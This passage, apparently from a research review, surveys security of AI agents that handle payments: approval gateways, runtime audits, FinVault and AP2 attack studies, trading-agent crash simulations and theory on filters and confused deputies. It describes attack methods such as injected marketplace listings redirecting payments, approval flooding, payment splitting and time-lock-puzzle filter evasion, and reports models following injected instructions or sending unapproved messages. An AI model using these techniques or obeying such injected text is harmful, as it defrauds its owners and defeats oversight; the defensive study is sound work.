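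European payment rules address this last problem for people paying online. The code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount and recipient, and the payer must see both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action the system executes.

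### Approval steps in ten agent runtimes

A runtime is the software that runs an agent's steps, saves its progress and pauses it when necessary. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK and the Model Context Protocol software library. They tested nine and examined the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Some runtimes have more than one approval mechanism and some have none, so the totals in the table differ.

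| Desired property | Result |
|---|---|
| The approval covers only the exact action | 3 of 8 mechanisms passed, 1 passed in part and 4 failed |
| Each approval works once | 2 of 7 passed; the other 5 repeated the action after a return to an earlier saved state |
| The runtime limits the number of requests | None of 7 |
| An outsider can verify who approved what | None, based on a reading of the code and documentation |

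The OpenAI Agents SDK passed the first test because it rejects a resumed action whose inputs differ from the approved ones. LangGraph and Agno failed it because they run whatever inputs are stored when the agent resumes. An earlier paper had reported this problem in Agno up to version 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in version 3.1.3, so updating just past the reported versions would not have fixed it.

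To exploit these failures, an attacker generally needs access to the function that resumes the agent or to its saved state, or must already control the agent. A public post alone would not be enough. The audit tested what the runtimes provide by default, but a developer can add checks, and a payment service may run its own before it signs. The audit did not test the approval steps in Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

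### Binding an approval to its effect

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up, which runs on a separate computer that the agent cannot control. It binds an approval to one action in four steps:

1. The gateway converts the agent's proposed call into a standard description, Δ, which includes the tool, the recipient, the amount and every other input.
2. It calculates h = H(Δ), where H is a hash function that produces a short fingerprint. Changing any input changes the fingerprint.
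3. The owner's phone shows a card that the gateway has generated from Δ. If the owner agrees, the phone signs a message that includes h and a one-time identifier.
4. The gateway executes its stored copy of Δ once. If the agent resubmits the call with different inputs, the gateway rejects it.

The researchers compared nine designs, from no approval to the full gateway. They ran 27,108 scripted trials in which a fully compromised agent attacked simulated accounts and files. Programs stood in for the human approver. Some compared every detail, and others missed differences at rates the researchers chose.

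Four of the attacks took place after approval: changing the inputs, reusing the approval, extending it to a new recipient and redirecting an approved file path. All four succeeded every time when the approval was not tied to a particular action, and none succeeded against the full gateway. These trials mainly confirm that the software works as designed. A gateway that executes only its stored description will reject a changed description every time, so the number of trials adds little to the finding.

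Binding approval to a specific action was less effective on its own against stretched approvals. Other designs with this binding treated the changed recipient as a new request and showed it to the approver. The attack still succeeded 20% of the time because the researchers had assumed that the simulated approver would miss the change at that rate.

### What the approver sees

An approval can match the action exactly and still be a mistake if the approver has read a misleading description. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to send a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a hidden recipient and describes the email as the user requested it, but an approval card generated from the actual tool call lists both recipients.

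Kodathala and colleagues gave such choices to 15 language models, because some agents already use a model as the approver. The models refused 30% of the attacks when given only the agent's description, and 98% when given the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because the test cards contained placeholder text where a real message would have been. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, that rate would have been about 2%.

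The improvement depends on the approver using the card. The researchers replayed 609 combinations of tasks and attacks in which the agent lied about what it was doing. With a simulated approver that compared the action with the task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3% of the time with the full gateway. With an approver that believed the agent whenever its explanation was visible, attacks succeeded 54% of the time in both setups. Removing the agent's explanation reduced that approver's rate to 5%.

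For a payment, the card should therefore show the actual recipient and amount, and either omit the agent's explanation or keep it clearly separate. Those two fields are not always enough. A simulated approver missed more attacks with a short card than with a full one, because the harmful detail was sometimes in another input.

No people took part in any of these tests. The 98% figure comes from language models judging 23 short attack examples, and the simulated approvers' error rates were assumptions. The experiments are good evidence that a misleading description can hide an attack, but they don't show how often a tired or hurried person would notice the attack on an approval card.

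### What approval did not stop

Flooding means sending so many approval requests that the approver eventually accepts a bad one. It succeeded every time when the gateway had no limit on requests. With limits, it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials against a simulated human approver, depending on how the limits were set. The rates were the same for every design that tied the approval to the action. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the margin of error is wide. Limits reduce the number of requests an attacker can make, but the approver may still wrongly accept any one of them.

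Asking for approval less often also carries a risk, because some attacks then need no approval. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers who became more likely to accept requests as they received more of them. In the central version of the simulation, 35% of attacks succeeded when the gateway required approval for every action, and 62% succeeded when it required none. Requiring approval only for amounts and new recipients lowered the rate to 31%, but most of those successes were actions that no longer required approval. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so developers can't use these results to determine which policy is best.

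The effect of an "allow similar" option depended on how careful the simulated approver was. With an attentive but imperfect approver, the option reduced successful stretching of approvals from 20% to zero, because the gateway would not extend the approval to a new recipient. With a careless approver, it raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one bad approval also covered later uses.

Approving payments on a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with using a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer. The attacker could not take over that screen in the experiments, so they did not test the phone's main advantage. Kodathala and colleagues still see a use for the phone when the agent's computer may be compromised or the owner may later need to prove who approved a payment.

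Approval also can't stop payments that the rules allow without it. When the gateway required approval only for large payments, an agent could avoid it every time by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. A limit on the combined total stopped this in every trial. By default, the gateway required a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes. Smaller thefts could still get through, but the limit did not depend on anyone noticing what the agent was doing.

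## Benchmarks, protocol tests and surveys of financial agents

Most of the experiments so far gave agents files, emails or questions to handle. Other researchers have built simulated banks, shops and stock markets, where an attack can change an account, a purchase or a trade. Attack success rates in these tests range from 0% to 100%, mainly because some tested a model's judgement and others tested code that behaves the same way with any model.

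### From AgentDojo to FinVault

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, hides instructions in material an agent retrieves. Its 949 scenarios cover banking, travel and workplace tasks, but none targets a payment protocol, according to Louck's *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026). Mao and colleagues say it also omits attacks specific to finance. Both works use AgentDojo for comparison and do not rerun its banking tasks, so they give no success rate for current models on those tasks.

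*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a finance benchmark released in January 2026. It has 31 simulated workplaces, where agents do jobs such as approving loans, reviewing insurance claims and checking international transfers. The agents' tools change a real database inside the sandbox, and the surrounding software checks permissions and keeps an audit log. Earlier benchmarks often gave tools scripted replies, which made it hard to tell whether an attack had any effect beyond the agent's text.

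The researchers planted 107 vulnerabilities modelled on violations that regulators had found. They wrote an attack on each one in eight styles, for a total of 856 attacks, and added 107 legitimate requests. A program decides whether an attack has triggered vulnerability v by evaluating

f_v(s, a, h) = 1 if, for at least one condition c of v, f_t(a, c) ∧ f_s(s, c) ∧ f_c(h, c)

Here a is the agent's action, s is the system's state and h is the conversation history. The three tests check whether the inputs to a tool broke the condition, whether the change to the system broke it, and whether the conversation met the criteria for that vulnerability. An agent that promises to approve a bad loan but never approves it has not failed the test.

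The table gives the success rates for three of the eight styles and the average for all eight. Each rate for a single style comes from 107 attacks. All ten models now have successors, so these figures show how things stood in early 2026.

| Model | Encoded text | Impersonating an authority | Role play | All eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 41.1% | 43.9% | 64.5% | 50.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 46.7% | 35.5% | 51.4% | 42.3% |
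| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 33.6% | 47.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 43.0% | 27.1% | 42.1% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 15.9% | 29.9% | 32.7% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 25.2% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 9.3% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 10.3% | 14.0% | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 6.7% |

Averaged over the ten models, encoding succeeded 21.5% of the time, the lowest rate of any style. Impersonating an authority succeeded 25.0% of the time and role play 33.2%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, however, encoding did best of the three, though the gap between 8.4% and 5.6% is only three attacks.

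These results don't show that encoding weakens an attack, because FinVault has no plainly worded version of each attack to serve as a control. The models also ran without an input filter, so an encoded message had little to evade except the model's own refusal. Every attack arrives as a user's request, so the benchmark doesn't test orders passed on by another agent. Attacks that impersonate an authority come closest to testing transitive trust, but the false claim still comes directly from the attacker.

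Most of the planted vulnerabilities don't involve theft. Compliance violations make up 35% and fraudulent approvals 28%. The rest are bypassed permissions, leaked information and evaded audits. In the four scenarios about payments and settlement, success rates ranged from 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41.1% for the two Qwen models.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that models come to trust an attacker over several turns. They cite a 64.5% success rate for gradual persuasion on Qwen3-Max, but their table gives 38.3%, one of the two lowest rates for that model, so the conclusion lacks support.

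The tests included three guard models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe. LLaMA Guard 4 caught 61.1% of attacks but flagged 29.9% of legitimate requests. LLaMA Guard 3 flagged 43.9% of legitimate requests and only 37.4% of attacks. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged the fewest legitimate requests, at 12.2%, but missed more than three quarters of the attacks.

### What an AP2 mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to prove to merchants and payment companies that a buyer authorised an agent's purchase. The proof is a mandate, a signed record of what the buyer allowed. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026.

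In that version, the merchant signs the final checkout, and software computes a fingerprint of it. A Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the payment companies both contain this fingerprint, so the payment fails if someone later changes the item or the price.

A buyer who is present approves both mandates on a screen that no language model controls. A buyer who will be away instead signs "open" mandates, which set limits such as a maximum price. The agent later uses its own key to sign the mandates for a particular purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check that the purchase is within the buyer's limits.

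AP2 protects a mandate from the moment of signing. Before that, the agent has to work out what the mandate should say, and it does so from catalogues, tool results and other agents' messages. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a buyer who wants one camera for at most $50 and leaves the agent to buy it:

1. A software update changes the prompt of a sub-agent that checks mandates against the buyer's request. It now accepts a deviation if the circumstances seem to justify it.
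2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. The merchant's quote tool returns that range and names no recipient.
3. The shopping agent drafts an open mandate with a ceiling of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money. The sub-agent raises no warning.
4. The buyer sees the $80 described as headroom for the checkout and approves it.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and every check passes.

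This is permission elevation because the mandate allows more than the buyer asked for, even though all the signatures are genuine. The buyer relied on a false explanation from the merchant and on a checking agent that no longer worked, though the buyer arguably agreed to the $80 because the screen displayed it. Ordinary code could have compared the $80 with the buyer's $50 and refused to continue.

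Another demonstration relied on transitive trust. A shop's competitor ran a tool server on a shared platform and gave one of its tools nearly the same name as the official price-quote tool. Some requests went to the competitor's tool, which returned correct prices and collected the identifiers of live transactions. The competitor then used one of these identifiers to call tools reserved for the service that issues payment credentials. Because the call came through a trusted channel, that service answered without checking which company had made it.

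These demonstrations ran on the researchers' own test system, because they found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine. They establish that the attacks can work under the stated conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. The study also lists 48 threats and rates eight as high risk, using scores that combine conventional severity with features of agents such as autonomy. For poisoned text that reaches the agent before signing, the score is

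(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

The threshold for high risk is 7.0, so judging one or two features slightly differently would have put this threat in the medium band. The scores rank threats and are not probabilities.

### Thirty trials with a shopping agent

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) attacked an earlier version of AP2. They built a shopping system of four agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced, and always asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They ran ten trials without an attack and ten with each of two attacks.

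In one attack, a merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first. The agent did so in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the buyer's requirements. In the other, a malicious user asked for data belonging to other customers and got some in two of the ten trials.

With so few trials, the margins of error are wide. Ten successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate as low as about 70%, and two in ten with anything from about 3% to 56%. Every trial used the same task, so the results may differ for other products.

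The ranking attack shows how a seller can influence a purchase without altering a signature. Debi and colleagues measured which product ranked first, but not whether anyone paid for it. In the version they tested, the buyer still had to approve the cart and the payment, and might have noticed that the product was wrong.

### The Ariel University paper

Louck's paper is the primary source for July 2026 news reports about Ariel University's work on payments between agents. In one of them, *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда*, Antipov (2026) adds that Louck notified the three affected vendors on 6 July.

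Louck separates "semantic" attacks, whose success depends on the model, from "structural" ones, which exploit the surrounding software and can succeed with any model. The paper lists 33 structural vulnerabilities: 11 in CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents; 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents framework; and 14 in AP2. One of the 33 is a chain of three others, so there are 32 distinct flaws.

When CoralOS hires an agent from another server, it requests a wallet address from that server and prepares a payment to whatever address it receives. A malicious server can supply its own address. This flaw is a case of transitive trust between two programs, and a better model would not help because no language model is involved in the decision.

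Other flaws let one approval work twice. A program may check that a payment token is unused and mark it as used a moment later. If two requests arrive together, both can pass the check before either marks the token. In Louck's test with two worker processes, this happened in 30% of trials when the gap was 0.1 milliseconds, in 57% when it was 2 milliseconds, and every time when the requests were synchronised. It never happened with a single process.

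The paper's 100% success rate means that a flaw works whenever the attacker meets its conditions, and does not measure how many payments an attacker could steal. The conditions can be demanding, such as control of a marketplace server or access to its logs. Louck also assumes each platform's default settings, which include no allowlist of payment destinations.

The AP2 findings need particular care because Louck tested the protocol's sample code. Louck calls all three platforms production systems, but Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2. Louck tested only one of the 14 flaws live and identified the other 13 by reading the code. The flaw tested live was in a merchant's tool server that answered callers without checking who they were, and the Go version of AP2 doesn't have it. Eleven of the other flaws would persist in both versions, including three that come from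 the specification itself.

Louck also tested a semantic attack, in which a marketplace listing for a payment service contained an instruction for the agent to send the money to the attacker's address. Louck ran the attack 180 times on each of eight models. Antipov's report identifies most of the model versions.

| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large | 99% to 100% |
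| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Louck attributes the zeros to alignment training, but the experiment compared finished products and did not vary their training. OpenAI and Google also gave safety training to the models that failed. The trials do show that a model's size and age are poor guides to its safety, since Claude 3 Haiku is both small and old. Like FinVault's rates, these figures are for models that newer ones have since replaced.

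### Trading agents: attack or weak design?

An agent that trades shares can lose its owner's money even if nobody steals it. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and examined the code of the seven whose code was public. None of the 15 designs includes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. None of the seven public programs has code outside the model that enforces a limit on losses or position size.

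Some programs also lack safeguards that their papers describe. The paper on QuantAgent, for example, presents a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss rule, but neither is in the code. None of these research prototypes can send an order to a broker as released, but the missing safeguards become dangerous when somebody connects one to an account.

Wang and Saxena first asked three models what they would do with 300 shares in various market conditions. Some of the prompts included a false, unsourced report that the company was under investigation. GPT-5.6-luna chose to sell in 77% of those cases, and DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash chose to sell every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. The report contained no injected instruction, so a filter that looks for such instructions would have nothing to detect.

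The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one stock. Each simulated agent held 300 shares and decided every four minutes whether to trade, using the probabilities measured for one of the models. Other simulated investors bought when the price fell below $100, the stock's true value. The table shows the deepest price fall, averaged over 50 runs with 400 agents.

| Event | Attacker | No agents | GPT-5.6-luna | DeepSeek-v4-flash | Gemini-3.5-flash |
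|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report | Yes | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Large ordinary sale | No | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Crash that begins elsewhere | No | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Of the three events, only the false report is an attack. Someone who had bet on prices falling could profit from it without compromising any agent. In the other two, the extra losses come from a design that lets the model decide each sale from the price. DeepSeek's agents sold as the market fell, which pushed it down further, while GPT-5.6-luna's agents did not react to prices alone.

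Much of the damage came from the speed of the agents' orders. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares, the same number as in the large ordinary sale, which took ten minutes and lowered the price by 2.6%. After the false report, the agents' orders all arrived within about four minutes, before the other investors could absorb them.

Requiring a second source removed the effect of the false report but did nothing about the two events without an attacker. An automatic ten-minute freeze after a sharp fall worked in all three events, cutting the fall after the false report to 1.1% and returning the other two to their levels without agents.

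A badly chosen loss limit made price falls worse. When the researchers added a rule that sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each forced sale pushed other agents past their own limit. A rule that stopped the agent from trading after the same loss did not have this effect.

The size of these crashes depends on the simulation's assumptions. Every agent in a run followed the same model and held the same stock, and the market was as shallow as that of a thinly traded company. The selling probabilities came from only nine answers per market condition. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the ordinary sale into a crash varied from 0% to 100%, but the response to the false report varied much less.

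### Comparing the designs

| Work | How the attack arrives | What counts as success | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | User's request | A forbidden change in a simulated firm | 856 attacks on each of 10 models |
| Debi and colleagues | Product description or user's request | Top ranking, or another customer's data | 10 trials per condition, 1 model |
| Aviv and colleagues | Merchant, tool server or shared platform | A working demonstration | 5 demonstrations |
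| Louck, software flaws | Malicious server, logs or simultaneous requests | A flaw confirmed live or in the code | 33 findings |
| Louck, model trials | Marketplace listing | Model follows the instruction | 180 trials on each of 8 models |
| Wang and Saxena | False news, or no attack | Sale of shares, then a fall in price | 324 main decisions per model, 50 runs per setting |

Averaging these results would be meaningless because a success can mean a bad loan, a shoe at the top of a list or a stolen payment. The rates also share three limitations.

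FinVault tests every model with the same 856 attacks. An adaptive attacker would drop the attacks that failed and refine those that worked, so a low success rate on a fixed list can understate the risk. Even without adaptation, having several attempts helps the attacker. In FinVault, 6.7% of individual attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but at least one of the eight attack styles worked on 26.2% of the vulnerabilities.

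A model may also recognise an old attack. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini-3.5-flash a false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. With Barack Obama's name in the text, the model sold in 28% of cases, and many of its other replies identified the hoax. When they replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%. A model could likewise score better on a published benchmark by remembering its attacks.

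A sandbox with simulated money can confirm that an agent took a forbidden action, but not that anyone would have lost money, because a real bank might block the transfer or recover the money later. But real firms connect agents to more systems than a sandbox contains, which gives attackers more ways in. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are simpler than real ones and that their success rate counts trivial and disastrous breaches equally.

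The rates from FinVault, the shoe-shopping trials and Louck's marketplace test were measured on older models and are now historical. Wang and Saxena used newer models, though one of the trading programs they examined had already moved to GPT-6. Software flaws remain when a model improves, though a software update can fix them. The next version of CoralOS fixed only one of Louck's 11 findings.

### Where evidence is thick and thin

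In their April 2026 survey of agentic commerce, Mao and colleagues describe 12 paths by which a failure in one layer causes harm in another. For each path they list works that demonstrate it directly and works that support it only by inference.

| Path | What happens | Direct works | Indirect works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Injected text leads to a signed payment | 3 | 0 |
| Tool to reasoning | False data from a tool distorts a decision | 3 | 0 |
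| Tool to transaction | A tool alters a payment after a correct decision | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain to integrity | A tampered plugin changes transactions | 2 | 2 |
| Agent to market | A counterparty exploits a model's biases in negotiation | 2 | 4 |
| Collusion to escrow | Dishonest evaluators release funds held for a deal | 2 | 4 |
| Price feed to position | Small false prices gradually distort a portfolio | 2 | 2 |
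| Prompt to key | Injected text gets round the protection of a key | 1 | 3 |
| Identity to market | Fake identities build trust and manipulate a market | 1 | 0 |
| Negotiation to compliance | Split payments avoid money-laundering checks | 1 | 3 |
| Model to authorisation | A hidden fault in a model defeats a spending check | 1 | 3 |
| Regulation to integrity | A legal gap allows laundering | 1 | 3 |

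Mao and colleagues define direct support as a confirmed incident, a working demonstration or an experiment. Five of the 12 paths have only one direct work. The 22 entries for direct works come from only 17 sources, one of which appears under three paths, so the other paths look better supported than they are. Despite the definition, both direct works for dishonest evaluators are documents that propose or describe a protocol, which can reveal a weakness without showing that anyone has exploited it.

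Most of the evidence concerns injected text and misleading tools, the usual routes for transitive trust. There is less evidence of failures that reach keys or spending rules. The path from model to authorisation is the closest to permission elevation, and Mao and colleagues call it speculative. Their list also predates the camera demonstration, in which a merchant widened a mandate without any hidden fault in the model.

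In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey 17 kinds of attack on financial AI. They class invisible characters and look-alike letters as a separate kind of prompt injection, while none of the 12 paths separates encoded instructions from plain ones. They also warn that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks, not under real financial conditions.

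## What theory says about filters, borrowed authority and approval

Theorists have proved limits on what an input filter can catch (encoding tricks), on how a program can safely use its privileges for someone else (transitive trust), and on when a service can be sure that a person approved an action (permission elevation). Unlike benchmark results, which go out of date with each new model, these proofs hold for as long as their assumptions do. They establish that some guarantees are impossible, but they can't be used to estimate how often thefts will happen.

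### Filters and time-lock puzzles

An input filter normally has to use less computing power than the model it protects. If it were just as powerful, a developer could use it in place of the model and would then need something else to check it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use this gap to prove that no such filter can catch every harmful prompt for every possible model.

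Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which one person can create quickly but anyone else needs a long, preset amount of computation to solve. Using more computers in parallel doesn't help. The best-known version, from 1996, asks for the value of

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret primes, r is a random number, t sets the amount of work, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times in sequence. The puzzle's creator can use the two primes to shorten the calculation.

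For example, take n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, and uses the remainder, 4, as the new exponent, which gives 2^4 = 16 directly. With primes hundreds of digits long, t can be large enough to occupy the solver for hours.

The proof hides a harmful instruction behind such a puzzle:

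1. The attacker encrypts the instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted text together look like random bits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices between words. The attacker makes those choices with the bits from step 1, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
3. The filter would have to solve the puzzle to find anything wrong, and it doesn't have time.
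4. The model has more time. It recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

According to the theorem, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, some attacker can send some model prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. Cryptographers widely assume that time-lock puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it. Ball and colleagues note that quantum algorithms would break the version of the puzzle described above, and that newer versions use a mathematical problem that may resist them.

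Ball and colleagues built the model in step 4 for the proof, which limits what the theorem means in practice. The model searches every prompt for a hidden instruction to obey, and they acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem rules out a filter that stops every attack on every possible model, but a filter can still stop most attacks on a particular one. The theorem is therefore consistent with the characters-per-token filter's good results on five common encodings.

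Ball and colleagues argue that flaws which look artificial can still become real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts, which exploited a weakness that people had regarded as theoretical. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) found that deployed systems have the same exploitable gap in computing power between filter and model. A milder form of this gap may also let ordinary ciphers through, because a filter built on a small model could miss a cipher that only larger models can read.

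A second theorem covers filters that check the model's output. Such a filter can fail even if it has more computing time than the model, but only where it is hard to judge whether an output is harmful. A payment is often easy to judge, because a short program can check the recipient against an allowlist and the amount against a spending cap.

Ball and colleagues conclude from both theorems that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, and that external filters therefore cannot make it safe. This conclusion is too broad for payments, because a spending cap works without judging what a message means, although it can't determine whether the owner wanted a particular payment below the cap.

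There is a related limit inside the model. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same internal form. They show that the lowest possible error in identifying which is which depends on how much the two kinds of text overlap in that form. If both kinds are equally common, the minimum error is

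(1 − D) / 2

where D is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. At D = 0.98, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. Perfect prevention inside such a model is therefore impossible whenever the two overlap at all, but training could make the error small.

### The confused deputy

The standard account of transitive trust, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), predates language models. It tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file,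 but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

One obvious fix, checking for the billing file's name, would have missed other sensitive files. Another, banning writes to the whole directory, would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's. The compiler had no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

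He recommended capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. Instead of naming an output file, the user would give the compiler a capability for it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

An agent with a payment tool is in the compiler's position. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without saying that the task is read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the order. The service can verify who is calling, but it can't detect that the email led the first agent to exceed its instructions.

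Models can also confuse two sources of authority when nobody is attacking them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked the agent to do an internal task that its principal had authorised and to send an outsider a message that the principal had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the principal stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. All three models now have successors.

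### An example with permission sets

Suppose a stranger may only ask an agent questions, while a relaying agent may ask and pay:

Stranger = {ask}

Relay = {ask, pay}

When the relay passes on the stranger's request, the request should carry only the permissions that both of them have:

{ask} ∩ {ask, pay} = {ask}

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the items that appear in both sets. Since "pay" is not in the intersection, the payment system refuses the order, whatever wording the relay uses.

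| Who first asked | That party's permissions | Relay's permissions | What the request carries | Payment order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | ask | ask, pay | ask | Refused |
| Owner | ask, pay | ask, pay | ask, pay | Allowed |
| Owner, through a relay that may not pay | ask, pay | ask | ask | Refused |

In May 2026 Bankrbot gave Grok's post the full permissions of Grok's account, although a stranger had prompted the post. The intersection rule would also have made the membership NFT irrelevant, because the NFT could add permissions to Grok's set but not to the stranger's, and the result would still have been {ask}. However, to apply the rule, Bankr would have needed a record that the request came from a stranger, and Grok's public reply did not include one in a form that Bankrbot checked.

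Programming languages have used this rule for decades. Fournet and Gordon's *Stack Inspection* (2002) analyses a method in which the system checks the whole call stack, the list of functions that have been called but have not yet finished. A request gets only the rights that every function on the list has. Trusted code can override the check for particular permissions, but is then responsible for how they are used.

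The stack omits code that has already finished, even if its result affects what happens next. The same gap would matter for an agent that reads a web page and makes a payment a minute later, because the page's author is no longer part of any active request. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, proposed also tracking code that has already run. Under their model, as Banerjee and Naumann summarise it, running a piece of code can reduce a program's permissions but not increase them.

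Applied to agents, this rule would block payments for the rest of the session once the agent had read a stranger's post. This is safe but restrictive, because a shopping agent has to read merchants' pages, and after the first one it could not buy anything without an exception.

### Tracking who influenced a payment

Capabilities do not stop every confused-deputy attack. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. The definition requires, for each protected item, that the attacker either cannot affect what the program writes there or could have written the same value directly.

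Rajani and colleagues then proved that a program can use capabilities and still fail this test. Capabilities stop an attacker from supplying a destination it has no right to use, but the attacker can still influence what the program writes to destinations the program can already use. An agent that can pay only one registered supplier has the same weakness if a forged invoice can change the amount.

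They solve this by labeling each value with the trust level of the least trusted source that influenced it. If sources with trust levels a and b both influence a value, its label is a ⊓ b, the highest level that is no higher than either. The program may write the value to a protected place only if the label is at least as high as the level of that place's owner. The same mathematics applies to sets of permissions, where a ⊓ b is the intersection used above.

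This is a form of information-flow control for integrity, which prevents untrusted data from affecting trusted data. Rajani and colleagues show that freedom from confused-deputy attacks is a weaker requirement than full information-flow integrity, because it allows influence that gives the attacker no new abilities.

Labels have to cover choices as well as copied text. Suppose an untrusted email says only that one of two genuine invoices is urgent, and the agent pays that one first. The payment instruction contains no text from the email, but the email affected it. In the small programming language that Rajani and colleagues studied, labels that tracked only copying prevented all attacks under certain restrictions, and labels that also tracked choices did so without them.

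Applying this to a language model is difficult because its output can depend on anything in its context. The cautious approach is to give each output the label of the least trusted text the model has read, but this would block many legitimate payments. A more precise approach would identify the text that caused a tool call. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) define an ideal function that does this, but they note that the cause has to be inferred from a neural network and that a perfect version of the function may not exist.

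Both approaches need exceptions, which Rajani and colleagues call endorsements. In the compiler story, a user can legitimately affect the billing file because a longer program may cost more to compile. The compiler's owner endorses that influence but limits it to genuine charges. In a purchase, the buyer's approval of a particular merchant and price could serve as the endorsement.

A correct chain of permissions can still allow harm. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. Similarly, a payment allowlist without a spending cap will accept an inflated charge from a merchant on the list. Systems that enforce permissions therefore need to check amounts as well as sources.

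### When a service can be sure that a person approved

An owner's approval can authorise one payment or a wider permission, such as a higher spending cap. Breckenridge and colleagues found that some agents can get past an approval step, and proved when a protocol can prevent this. They call approval protected in this way "inalienable".

Their basic model has three parties: a person, a service such as a wallet provider, and the platform between them, such as the person's laptop. The agent controls the platform, and every message between the person and the service passes through it. The protocol must accept a genuine approval and must never accept one that the person did not give. The proof that it cannot do both has five steps:

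1. Assume that the protocol accepts genuine approvals. The person follows some procedure, such as reading a request and returning a code.
2. The person starts with no secret shared with the service, so everything they need for the procedure comes through the platform. The agent can read all of it.
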